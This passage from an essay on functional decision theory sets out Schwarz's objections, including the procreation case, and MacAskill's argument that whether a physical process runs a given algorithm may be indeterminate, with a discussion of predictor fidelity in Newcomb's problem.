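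The engineer could also change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would refuse to pay blackmailers, and one who cared about his twin as much as himself would cooperate with him in a prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz grants that such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is wondering whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, which makes his life much worse than it would have been under CDT. As Schwarz quotes them, Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT only where the outcome depends on the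 agent's own behaviour, and here it also depends on his father's. That restriction limits their claim, but FDT's advice to the man stays the same.

### What counts as running an algorithm?

William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that FDT's advice depends on whether a physical process counts as running a particular algorithm, and that there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator whose results have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. The same physical machine could be calculating the negative of each of our answers, or it could be calculating the same answers as ours in a country where the sign marks positive numbers.

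Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that FDT doesn't require two systems to run identical algorithms. The predictor only needs a model whose result depends on the chooser's function. The choice of description doesn't matter in this case, because under either one the foreign calculator would have displayed something else if the sum had come out differently.

It is hard to decide how closely a predictor must follow the chooser's reasoning for the prediction and the choice to count as outputs of the same computation. One predictor might know only that she studied philosophy, another might know which arguments she finds convincing, and a third might reconstruct her deliberation step by step. All three could be right 99 percent of the time. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking both boxes against the first and only one against the third, so its advice has to change somewhere between them,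 even though the accuracy and the payoffs stay the same. A chooser who is unsure whether a predictor models her function can assign that possibility a probability and one-box if it exceeds one in a thousand. But if MacAskill is right that there is sometimes no fact about which algorithm is running, then in those cases she has nothing to assign a probability to, and FDT gives her no way to calculate the answer.
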